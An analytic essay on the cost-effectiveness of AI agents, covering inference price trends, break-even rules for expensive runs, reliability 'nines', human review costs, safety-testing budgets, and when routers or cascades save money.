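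The critic's data suggest that expensive successes lengthened GPT-5's horizon by about 75%, from 2 hours to 3.5. Horizons double about every three months, so this gain equals two and a half months of progress. Limiting spending to 1/32 of human cost shortened Claude Opus 4's horizon only modestly. High spending therefore raises the record somewhat, but it doesn't seem to explain why the record keeps rising.

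All these hourly figures depend on METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5's $120 an hour could then be between $52 and $276. Accounting for failed human attempts lengthened horizons by 28–47%, which would reduce hourly costs by roughly a quarter to a third. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate of horizons is much better established than the hourly costs.

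Measuring tasks by how long they take humans may also distort the shape of the cost curves. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for them. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A curve might climb quickly to about half an hour and then flatten because the next tasks are much harder, which would affect where Ord's sweet spots fall. Horizons may also become less useful for this purpose as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

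### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

A capability that is expensive when it first appears may soon be cheap. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that every model in Ord's analysis was state of the art at release, so the analysis doesn't show how the price of the same abilities changes afterwards. Ord had allowed for this by saying that users would have to wait for costs to come down.

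In one example from Epoch AI, a research group, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million for a similar score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold over a year.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by a factor of 13 a year on average. An OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The cost fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at a rate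 equivalent to a factor of 75 a year. Two years later, the rate had slowed to a factor of 4.7 a year.

If a new capability costs N times what users are willing to pay, and its price falls by a factor of k each year, it becomes affordable after ln(N)/ln(k) years. For a capability that costs ten times what users will pay, that takes 11 months if prices fall 13-fold a year and 17 months if they fall fivefold.

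These benchmarks consist mainly of short questions and games, and agent work could get cheaper more slowly. Human checking doesn't get cheaper when tokens do. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks but fail more easily on other tasks, so the measured price declines may overstate the savings in practice.

Measures of cost per task still show large declines. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* uses data from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, and concludes that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth as much in August 2026 as a year earlier. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. On CoworkerBench, GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort passed slightly more often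 than the older GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, at about a seventeenth of the cost.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found much smaller savings in a wider market of 3,208 models from 86 providers. Quality-adjusted prices per token fell by about half each year, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased their token use faster than token prices declined. Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model at each score, whereas Zhu's index is closer to a market average, which probably explains much of the difference. A buyer may therefore have to keep switching models to get the larger savings.

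The estimated rate of price change also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu excluded benchmarks flagged for contamination (models may have seen the questions in training), the estimate changed by two thirds, although the ranking of models hardly changed.

### The cost of the highest score

The price of a fixed score can fall while the cost of the highest score rises. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a new record takes a hundred times as much of it, that record costs ten times as much as the last one. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured both trends between April 2024 and November 2025.

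They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available prices, then estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time. The first two columns of figures in the table show the results for models that offered either a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. A separate analysis of these models estimated how fast scores improved, with and without an adjustment for cost. The last two columns apply those rates of improvement to a model that starts with a score of 50%.

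| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price of a fixed score | 90% interval | Score after a year, no adjustment | Score after a year, cost held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 79% | 66% |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 93% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 75% | 71% |

Holding cost fixed removes about half of the yearly progress on the science questions, measured on a logarithmic scale, but much less on mathematics and software. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, improved mathematics and software skills without directly raising the cost of using the models. The software result is the most relevant to agents but also the weakest, with only 13 data points. The interval for its price trend runs from a rise in price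 to a fall of more than thirtyfold.

The cost of running the best-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark, but that estimate comes from only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Among those models, adjusting for cost left the rate of progress on the science questions unchanged and made progress in mathematics look faster. Newer record-setting models generally cost more, so with this few models the analysis can hardly separate the effect of spending from the effect of time.

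The rise in cost isn't inevitable. With both models at maximum effort on CoworkerBench, GPT-6.2 Astra passed more often than GPT-6 Astra and cost less than a third as much per run.

Agents that start out much cheaper than people can also remain competitive at first, even if the best score becomes more expensive. An agent that started at 3% of human cost and whose hourly cost tripled every year would take just over three years to become as expensive as a person. Ord's growing delay would begin after that. If prices for existing capabilities were falling tenfold a year, the wait for each new capability to become affordable would lengthen by almost six months every year. If hourly costs are steady, as the critic found, the delay never starts.

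## When a small gain is worth a large bill

An operator who can wait will pay less as token prices fall, but one with work to do today has to decide whether to pay for the expensive option. That depends on what a success is worth and what a failure costs, and both vary much more from task to task than token prices do.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a success is worth V dollars to the operator and a failure costs L dollars. A path that succeeds with probability R and costs C dollars is then worth RV − (1 − R)L − C per task on average. The expensive path is worth more than the cheap one when

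(V + L) × (R₂ − R₁) > C₂ − C₁.

V and L are added because each extra success brings in V and also avoids L. In the running example, the expensive path costs $9 more and raises the success rate by five percentage points, so it is worth using only if V + L exceeds $180, the marginal cost per extra success.

If a programmer on $120 an hour could make a routine code fix in an hour, a success is worth at most $120, because the operator could pay the programmer instead. If a test suite catches every failure before it does harm, L is zero, so the five points are worth at most $6 and don't justify spending $9. For a fix that would take the programmer two hours, they are worth at most $12. But an operator with such a test suite should retry the cheap path first, which adds 21 points for 30 cents a task if attempts are independent.

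The result changes if failures can reach customers. Suppose one failed fix in 20 gets past the tests and causes a production fault that costs $5,000. The average failure then costs $250, V + L is $370 for the one-hour fix, and the five-point gain is worth $18.50. The upgrade pays for itself if more than 1.2% of failures cause such a fault.

This calculation assumes that failures on both paths are equally likely to get through, which may be wrong. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites experiments by Zhou and colleagues on older models. Models trained to follow instructions were right more often, but they gave plausible wrong answers more often too, and people overlooked some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions. If 10% of the expensive path's failures got through and only 5% of the cheap path's, production faults would cost an average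 of $125 per task on the expensive path and $75 on the cheap one. The upgrade would then leave the operator $53 worse off per task, despite its higher pass rate.

Operators can sometimes estimate the cost of an error from records. Zellinger and Thomson did this for medical diagnosis, using American data on malpractice lawsuits. They assumed that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, one in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, two thirds of lawsuits involve a genuine error, and each lawsuit costs $500,000. About one error in 1,500 then leads to a lawsuit, so the average error costs $333. This leaves out the harm to the patient, which could be much larger. They put the true figure between $100 and $1,000, a range that includes the $180 threshold.

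Zellinger and Thomson recommend that people who automate meaningful work should usually buy the most powerful model available, because mistakes cost far more than queries. The queries they had in mind cost between one and ten cents, even with the best reasoning models of 2025. Their advice is less safe for agents, whose runs can cost several dollars or more.

A one-off research problem can justify a far larger bill, though nobody can repeat it to measure the gain in success rate. OpenAI had about 10,000 agents work for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They solved it using about 130 billion tokens, according to 许 in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, a Chinese news report on an interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices, these tokens would cost about $100,000 if the mix of token types matched the 100-turn run in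 the first section, or $5.2 million if they were all output tokens.

The problem carries a $1 million prize. Counting only the prize, a $100,000 attempt would need to raise the chance of success by at least ten percentage points to break even, and a $5.2 million attempt would lose money even if it succeeded. OpenAI presumably valued the result, and what it learned about its models, at much more than the prize. A weaker model with a large budget might not have achieved the same result, since Noam Brown credits the use of many agents with at most 10% of the achievement.

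### Why points near the top can be worth more

Under the break-even rule, raising the success rate from 40% to 45% is worth as much as raising it from 95% to 100%, if each task stands alone. In a July 2026 review of capability measures, METR points out that the last five points can be far more valuable where reliability matters.

A small gain can be worth a large bill because a task is often one step in a longer job. If a job has 20 independent steps and all of them must succeed, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the job's success rate from 36% to 82%. The same four-point gain from 75% to 79% per step raises the job's success rate only from 0.3% to 0.9%.

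This can greatly lower the break-even point. If raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 99% costs $9, the upgrade adds $180 to the cost of a 20-step job and 46 points to its success rate. It pays if V + L for the whole job exceeds about $390. If the 20 steps were separate tasks, V + L would have to exceed $225 for each one, or $4,500 in total.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate H, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s:

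H = ln(s)/ln(p),

where p is the success rate per step. For a 50% chance of completing the job, H is about 14 steps when p is 95%, 69 when it is 99%, and 693 when it is 99.9%. Near the top, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of job the model can handle.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a long task that needed no planning. They supplied a dictionary that gave each word a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But without visible reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its attempts.

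The error rate also rose as the task went on, so the formula was too optimistic. When the researchers planted mistakes in the history, the models later made more of their own. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering did not. Extra reasoning may therefore be especially valuable in long jobs where nobody corrects errors. Agents that fix their own mistakes can do better than the formula predicts.

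Reasoning models could also do many more steps in a single response. GPT-5 managed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If those are the lengths at which each model succeeds half the time and the error rate is constant, their success rates per step are 99.97% and 99.84%, which would be hard to tell apart in a test of single steps.

Voting at each step can be a cheaper way to improve reliability than using a better model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes a method in which a model keeps answering the same step until one answer leads by k votes. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, its errors are independent and k is 2. The right answer then wins about 99.7% of the time, after an average of 2.2 attempts, and a 20-step job succeeds about 95% of the time. At $1 an attempt, the job costs about $44, compared with $200 for an 82% chance of success with an option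 that costs $10 a step. However, if the model misunderstands a step in the same way every time, the wrong answer will win the vote.

### Counting nines

To compare success rates near 100%, researchers often count powers of ten in the error rate, or "nines of reliability". The formula is

−log₁₀(1 − p),

so a success rate of 90% scores 1, 99% scores 2 and 99.9% scores 3. Going from 40% to 45% adds 0.04 on this scale, going from 70% to 75% adds 0.08, and going from 95% to 99% adds 0.70.

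Gains from compute can be steady on this scale even as they shrink in percentage points. In the earlier example, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the failure rate, which adds 0.3 nines.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the right scale depends on what the user values. They compare two software engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours of work and wants it to be right each time. Since success can't exceed 100%, this engineer will notice less and less difference between models as they improve. The other wants the agent to complete the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate, and keeps benefiting each time the error rate falls.

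The number of nines added to a success rate doesn't show how much money the gain saves, though. If tasks stand alone and every error costs $100, going from 90% to 99% saves an average of $9 a task, while adding another nine to reach 99.9% saves 90 cents.

High reliability is also hard to measure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated how often models fail on variations of a grade-school mathematics problem. The rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Either model would probably make no mistakes on a test of 500 such questions, but their chances of making none over 1,000 would be 78% and 54%, respectively.

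### Checking and repairing the work

When an agent fails, somebody often has to find the failure and do the work again. METR's review cites a cost formula from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, that includes this. The agent tries once, an expert reviews the result, and a person does the task if the agent has failed. The expected cost is

C + K + (1 − R)H,

where K is the cost of the review and H is the cost of having a person do the task. The table applies this to the running example with labour at $120 an hour. For simplicity, it assumes the same pass rates and agent costs for all three tasks.

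| Human time for the task | Time to review | Person alone | Cheap path | Expensive path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | $20 | $17 | $25 |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | $120 | $67 | $70 |
| 8 hours | 1 hour | $960 | $409 | $370 |

Review costs the same on both paths, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The expensive path is better when H exceeds $180, which is when the task would take a person more than 90 minutes. But the cost of review can determine whether an agent is worth using. If reviewing the ten-minute task took ten minutes, the cheap path would cost $27, while doing it by hand would still cost $20.

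The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every failure and that a repair takes as long as doing the task from scratch. If the agent's failed attempt saves the person half the work, the expensive path is worth the money only for tasks longer than three hours.

Gains at high success rates are also valuable because they can make review unnecessary. Suppose a review costs $30 and an error missed for lack of review costs $500 more than one a reviewer catches. Reviewing every result is worthwhile until the success rate reaches 94%. Below 94%, a better agent reduces repair costs but not review costs. Above 94%, the operator can stop reviewing, and each further percentage point saves $5 per task on top of the repair savings.

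### When a person becomes the better buy

Some tasks, such as making a program faster, have no clear pass mark, so the operator has to decide how much improvement to buy and whether to buy it from an agent or a person. In July 2026 METR proposed measuring agents on this kind of work by their expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent makes at least as much progress as a person would with the same money. Agents typically progress quickly at first and then slow down, while people progress more steadily, so a person becomes the better buy at larger budgets.

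METR measured the horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Two leading contestants told METR that six of their improvements, totaling 9.8%, took about 140 hours. That excluded general reading and discussion, so the true effort was probably greater. Using these interviews and a language model's estimates for other entries, METR settled on 16 hours of work per 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that is very roughly $2,500.

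METR then ran six models with budgets of up to $10,000 each. The budget included processor time for experiments, which made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested the results. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon and cut training time by roughly 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. Current frontier models are newer than any of these and might do better.

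The competition's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer rejected changes that were too closely fitted to the target, and described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs".

The horizon also depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% improvement cost $1,000 in labour instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120. If the same improvement cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400, which is more than METR spent on the run.

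An operator who can switch to human labour should normally do so before the agent reaches its horizon. Suppose an agent gains 1% for its first $500 and nothing afterwards. Its horizon is $2,500, because a person would cost that much to achieve the same gain, but the last $2,000 spent on the agent is wasted. The operator should stop the agent at $500 and pay a person for further progress, which saves $2,000 compared with using human labour from the start. Running the agent again might not repeat the saving, because it may find the same easy improvements.

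### What safety testers need to spend

Safety testers run simulated cyberattacks to find out what a well-funded user could achieve with a model. The testers don't profit when the model succeeds, so the break-even rule doesn't tell them how much to spend. A real user may have good reason to pay for a small gain. An attacker who expects to make $1 million from a successful attack could profitably spend up to $50,000 to raise the chance of success from 5% to 10%.

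In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk for the machine-learning conference ICML, Noam Brown argues that single-number benchmarks obscure trends that matter for safety as well as capability. Longer reasoning, better harnesses and teams of agents all let a model achieve more with more compute, so a score at one budget may be a poor guide to performance at a larger one. He proposes that evaluators report performance as a function of compute. He also wants preparedness frameworks, developers' policies for testing for dangerous capabilities and deciding on safeguards, to account for "realistic high-compute use". AISI similarly warns that underestimating agents matters more as people give them more autonomy and harder tasks.

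Testers can't always afford such budgets. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes attempt used 1,300 times the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for each run of The Last Ones. If a run on that scale cost $100,000, testing a model five times on each of 100 tasks would cost $50 million. Testers can instead run a few tasks at a high budget and extrapolate from cheaper runs on the rest, but this may miss abilities that appear only at high spending.

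Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that testing for dangerous capabilities gets much harder when models keep improving beyond the most compute per task they used in training. If improvement stopped there, a developer could find a model's maximum capability by testing it with that much compute. Some recent models keep improving far past that point, so such a test would underestimate them.

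Testers who make few attempts can also miss rare successes. If each attempt at an attack has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, a tester who makes 50 attempts has a 95% chance of seeing only failures. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Capabilities that only well-funded users can afford may also become cheap. Fogelson and colleagues note that some dangers, such as helping a novice through key steps in making a biological weapon, depend mainly on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold of ability. Developers with small budgets may eventually build models that cross it too. If prices fell 13-fold a year, as they did on the benchmarks in the last section, an attack that costs $100,000 today would cost about $7,700 in a year. A tester who paid for the $100,000 run today would have about a year's warning before many more people could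 afford the attack.

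## The argument for sending only hard tasks to the expensive path

The break-even rule treats an upgrade as all or nothing, but an operator can also use the expensive path for some tasks and the cheap path for the rest. In the running example this looks like an obvious saving, because at most a few tasks in a hundred need the expensive path. The argument for sending only hard tasks there has four premises:

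1. The cheap path solves most tasks.
2. The gain from the expensive path falls on a minority of tasks.
3. The operator can identify that minority.
4. Identifying it costs less than it saves.

Operators reserve the expensive path for hard tasks in two ways. They use a router, which picks a path before work starts, or a cascade, which tries the cheap path first on every task and switches to the expensive one if a verifier rejects the result.

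### What routers and cascades cost

Suppose at first that the expensive path solves every task the cheap path does, plus five more in every hundred. The table leaves out the cost of the router or verifier. Its last column compares each policy with sending every task to the cheap path.

| Policy | Cost per task | Success rate | Cost per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheap | $1 | 70% | |
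| Always expensive | $10 | 75% | $180 |
| Random half to each path | $5.50 | 72.5% | $180 |
| Cascade, perfect verifier | $4 | 75% | $60 |
| Cascade, verifier catches half of failures | $2.50 | 72.5% | $60 |
| Same, but also rejects 20% of correct work | $3.90 | 72.5% | $116 |
| Perfect router | $1.45 | 75% | $9 |

The cascade with a perfect verifier costs $1 for every task plus another $10 for the 30% that fail on the cheap path, an average of $4 per task. The perfect router sends only 5% of tasks to the expensive path, at $10 each, and the rest to the cheap path at $1, an average of $1.45. Nearly all of the savings come from the 25% of tasks that neither path can solve, because the router leaves them on the cheap path while the cascade spends another $10 on each.

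A verifier can miss failures or raise false alarms. Ahuja (2026), in *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference*, writes the escalated share of tasks as

e = s(1 − q) + fq,

where q is the cheap path's success rate, s is the share of its failures that the verifier catches, and f is the share of its correct answers that the verifier rejects. If s is 0.5 and f is 0.2, the cascade escalates 29% of tasks. Fourteen of those 29 points are false alarms, which add $1.40 to the cost per task and no successes.

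Missed failures lower the cascade's token cost but also its success rate. They can do much more harm than false alarms when a model makes repeated attempts, because each attempt gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong answer. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) simulated repeated attempts by small open models at hard problems. Rejecting 20% of correct answers hardly reduced the gain from dividing the attempts well, but accepting 5% of wrong answers almost eliminated it.

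### The break-even escalation rate

If the cheap path costs c and the expensive path costs C, a cascade costs c + eC per task. This is less than C when

e < 1 − c/C.

In the running example, a cascade saves money if it escalates fewer than 90% of tasks. A perfect verifier escalates only the cheap path's failures, so the cheap path has to succeed on more than 10% of tasks. The argument assumes that it solves most tasks, which is more than a cascade needs. In the same example, a verifier that catches every failure could also reject 85% of correct work, and the cascade would still save money.

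The limit on savings is lower when the two paths are close in price. On the coding tasks in *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 12 times as much as Kimi-K2.5, so the limit is 92%. On CoworkerBench, Gemini 4 Carbon cost $1.01 per run at low effort and $1.38 at high effort, so the limit is only 27%. Because the low setting failed 52% of the time, a cascade from low to high effort would cost about $1.73 per task even with a perfect verifier, which is more than using high effort for everything. For Claude Fable 5.2, the same calculation gives $4.92 for the cascade and $7.54 for maximum effort throughout.

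These figures assume that the escalated tasks have average costs, but hard tasks often cost more. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives an example of a router that sends 2% of requests to a model 25 times as expensive as the alternative. The router cuts the bill by a factor of 16.9 if all requests are the same length, but by a factor of only 1.46 if those 2% use 100 times as many tokens as the others. In the running example, if the expensive path still averages $10 but costs $20 on the tasks that the cheap path fails, the cascade costs $7 instead of $4.

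A cascade can also be cheaper than the expensive path yet cost more than a random mix with the same success rate. If the cascade's verifier rejects work at random, the cascade costs $1 + $10e, while the random mix costs $1 + $9e because it runs only one path per task. Ahuja considers a cheap model that is right 60% of the time and an expensive one that is right 95% of the time, and allows the cascade to do two percentage points worse than the expensive model. The cascade then saves money even with a useless confidence signal if the cheap model costs less than 5.7% as much as the expensive one, though a random mix would save more. If the cheap model costs over 65% as much, the cascade saves nothing even with a perfect signal.

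### Where the expensive path's gain falls

*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) compares a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, with the much larger GLM-4.7 on SWE-bench Verified. The paper groups the benchmark's 500 tasks by how long an experienced engineer would need to complete them. The last column is the gap in success rate multiplied by the number of tasks.

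| Human time | Tasks | Small model | Large model | Net extra tasks solved by large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 62% | 77% | 29 |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 261 | 36% | 68% | 84 |
| Over an hour | 45 | 2% | 36% | 15 |

The small model solved about 43% of the tasks, enough to make a cascade worth considering. On the hardest group it solved only 2%, so a cascade would be justified there only if the small model cost less than 2% as much as the large one.

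Zhou and colleagues describe the gap between the models as concentrated in hard tasks, which is true in relative terms. But there are so few hard tasks that they account for only 12% of the large model's extra successes. An operator who used the large model only for the hardest group would miss the other 88%. The gain also covers at least a quarter of all tasks, far more than the five in a hundred in the running example.

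The argument assumes that the expensive path helps with only a minority of tasks. That assumption fails if the path helps equally with all of them. Suppose every task has a 70% chance of success on the cheap path and a 75% chance on the expensive one. Then no router can do better than assigning tasks at random. With a perfect verifier, a cascade would pass 92.5% of tasks at an average cost of $4 per task, but allowing up to three cheap attempts would pass 97.3% at $1.39.

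Most workloads probably lie between these cases, so an operator with a verifier should find out how often a second cheap attempt succeeds before escalating. In the running example, escalating 30 failures costs $300 and gains five successes, or $60 per success. A $1 retry is better value if it solves more than one in 60 of those failures.

### Hard tasks and tasks worth escalating

A task is worth escalating when the expensive path is sufficiently more likely than the cheap path to solve it. Impossible tasks are hard, but escalating them gains nothing. In the running example, a router that escalated exactly the 30 tasks the cheap path fails would cost $3.70 per task, while one that escalated only the five worth escalating would cost $1.45. A router that escalated only the five hardest tasks would also cost $1.45 per task, but if those tasks were impossible, it would pass only 70%.

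*Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in the results of 16 public systems on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The paper treated the four weakest systems as the cheap path and the four strongest as the expensive one, then compared ways of choosing 75 tasks to upgrade. Upgrading the tasks that the 16 systems failed most often gave an overall success rate of 5.4%, compared with 18.0% for a random choice. There were 76 tasks that no system had solved, so all 75 upgrades went to tasks from that group and gained nothing.

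Harder tasks tended to gain less from the upgrade, with a correlation between difficulty and gain of −0.78, or −0.49 without the 76 unsolved tasks. This is partly because a task that even the strongest systems usually fail can show little gain. On a set of mathematics problems, the correlation was positive, at 0.26, and choosing by difficulty worked better. Whether difficulty is a useful guide to which tasks to escalate therefore depends on how many of the hard tasks the expensive path can solve.

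It also depends on the budget. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that attempt k + 1 is the first to succeed is

p(1 − p)^k.

As Bae points out, the gain from one more attempt after k attempts is largest when the chance of success per attempt, p, is 1/(k + 1). A second attempt helps most on a task with a 50% chance per attempt, and a hundredth attempt on a task with a 1% chance. *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) found the same pattern in practice. Its method gave most of the compute to easy and medium problems at the lowest budget, and to hard ones at the highest. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) likewise favours problems that the model has some chance of solving.

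Many published methods give harder problems more attempts. Bae tested several such rules, giving each the true success rates, and compared them with the best possible allocation. The best rule captured at least half of the possible gain on benchmarks that the model mostly solved, but at most 13% on hard benchmarks.

Under the break-even rule, the value of the task also matters. He and colleagues used a small language model to judge from each bug report how serious a failure would be, then upgraded the tasks it rated most serious. Success on the most serious tasks rose to 51.1%, compared with 19.4% for random upgrades, while the overall success rate barely changed.

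### Recognising those tasks

A router has to predict how much the expensive path will help before either path starts, and the task description may not contain enough information for that. In *SWE-Router*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out that two bug reports can read alike when one concerns a typo and the other a fault that spans several modules. So even the best possible router will make mistakes if it reads only the description.

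He and colleagues asked two language models to forecast how much each task would gain from a stronger system. The forecasts were almost uncorrelated with the actual gains (−0.07 to 0.05). A predictor trained on bug report text did no better than chance at identifying which SWE-bench Lite tasks would gain at all. Failed attempts were more informative. In a separate test with up to eight attempts per task, a language model scored each task's first attempt without seeing the official fix. Among tasks whose first attempt failed, one that a later attempt solved had a higher score than one that was never solved 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

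A router's probabilities can also be accurate on average without distinguishing easy requests from hard ones. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a cheap model that is right 90% of the time and an expensive one that is right 99% of the time. If a router predicts a 90% chance of success for the cheap model on every request, its predictions are correct on average but don't identify which requests the cheap model will get wrong. Reaching 98% accuracy then means sending 89% of all requests to the expensive model. With a 25-fold price difference, this cuts the bill by a factor of only 1.12 compared with sending every request to the expensive model.

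Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested four routers that tried to pick the most accurate of 15 models for each question. Perfect choices would have beaten the best single model by 4.4 points. The best router achieved about 9% of that gain, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and one that used a language model to choose picked the same model every time. The questions were mainly short, and the routers aimed for accuracy rather than savings, but identifying the exceptions is the same problem for either goal.

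Routing works better when the type of task indicates which model to use. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, tested a router on a combined set of mathematics and programming problems, with specialised models to choose from. The router scored 58.20, averaged over a range of budgets, compared with 45.21 for a simple mix of models. On SWE-bench, where all the tasks are bug reports, the router scored 40.47 and the simple mix 40.51. Their cascade scored 53.20 there, but it used the benchmark's own tests to check each fix, and a programmer with a new bug wouldn't have those tests.

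Records of past runs can also help with recurring tasks, such as a company's regular software tests. On the hardest problems in Bae's simulations, knowing how often a related model had solved each one raised the share solved from 14% to 27% with the same number of attempts. Without such information, no method beat trying the unsolved problems in turn.

### What it costs to find out

With a perfect, free verifier, the cascade saves $6 per task compared with always using the expensive path. If the operator would otherwise leave the work unchecked, three minutes of a programmer's time per task, at $120 an hour, would cancel this saving. A test suite that runs in seconds therefore suits a cascade much better than a human reviewer does. A perfect router would be cheaper than the cascade as long as the router cost less than $2.55 per task.

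Some systems estimate confidence by running the cheap path several times and checking whether the answers agree. Ahuja notes that this multiplies the cheap path's cost by the number of runs. With five runs per task and 30% of tasks escalated, the cascade would cost $8, and with seven runs it would save nothing.

A few exploratory turns are a cheaper source of information. Son and colleagues let a cheap model work for three turns, and a second model then reads the transcript and predicts whether the cheap model will succeed. In the 50-turn run from the first section, the first three turns account for about 6% of the total cost. If the expensive model takes over, it starts from the beginning, because reading the cheap model's reasoning can lead it to repeat the same mistakes. *Scrouting* (2026) similarly searches the software project before choosing a model.

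Escalation also takes time. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the average time per task rose from 41.6 minutes with the large model alone to 84.5 minutes with a cascade that gave the small model up to two hours. In the running example, a delay that long would cancel the $6 saving if each minute of waiting cost 14 cents. Cascades are therefore better for work that runs overnight than for work a programmer is waiting on.

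### Tasks that only the cheap path solves

The expensive path doesn't always solve everything the cheap one does, as the comparisons of effort settings showed. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, both paths solve the same 65, only the cheap path solves another 5, only the expensive path solves another 10, and neither solves the remaining 20. The cheap path still succeeds on 70% of tasks and the expensive path on 75%. A cascade with a perfect verifier now solves 80% of tasks for the same $4, because it keeps the 5 successes that the expensive path would have missed.

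A perfect router would also pass 80%, for $1.90. But the five tasks that only the cheap path solves may look just as hard as the ten that only the expensive path solves. If the router sends all 15 to the expensive path, it fails the five and passes 75%, for $2.35. A verifier that rejects 20% of correct work would also lose one of those five on average.

In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the cascade passed 73.4% of tasks and the large model alone passed 71.2%. The cascade could not have scored lower than the large model, because it kept every small-model fix that passed the benchmark's tests and tried the large model on the rest. The difference is about ten tasks, and each model had only one run per task, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt, which the large model alone didn't get.

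The result is much closer to what we would expect if the two models' failures overlapped completely than if they were independent. With independent failures, the cascade would have passed about 84% of the tasks. Ahuja's formula for a cascade's error rate assumes that the expensive model is equally likely to fail on any task, so it would greatly overstate the success rate here. No cascade or router can solve a task that all its models fail. Chen found that 67 models all failed the same 5.2% of problems on one mathematics benchmark.

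### One configuration for every task

A single mid-priced configuration is simpler than a router or cascade and may be just as good. The third path from the earlier example is mid-priced and passes 74% of tasks at $3 per task. Switching from it to the cascade with a perfect verifier costs $1 more per task and raises the pass rate by one point, which works out to $100 per extra success. If the verifier catches only half of the failures, the cascade passes 72.5% at $2.50 per task. The mid-priced path then passes 1.5 points more for an extra $0.50 per task, or about $33 per extra success. It also avoids the delay of running two paths in sequence.

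*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) compared cascades with single models on five benchmarks of questions and short programs, using a pool of eight models and nine ways of measuring confidence. For the same budget, cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate on average than the best single model. But this comparison didn't include random mixes, which also do better than a single model when the budget falls between two models' prices. Allowing more than two models didn't improve results in 118 of 135 comparisons.

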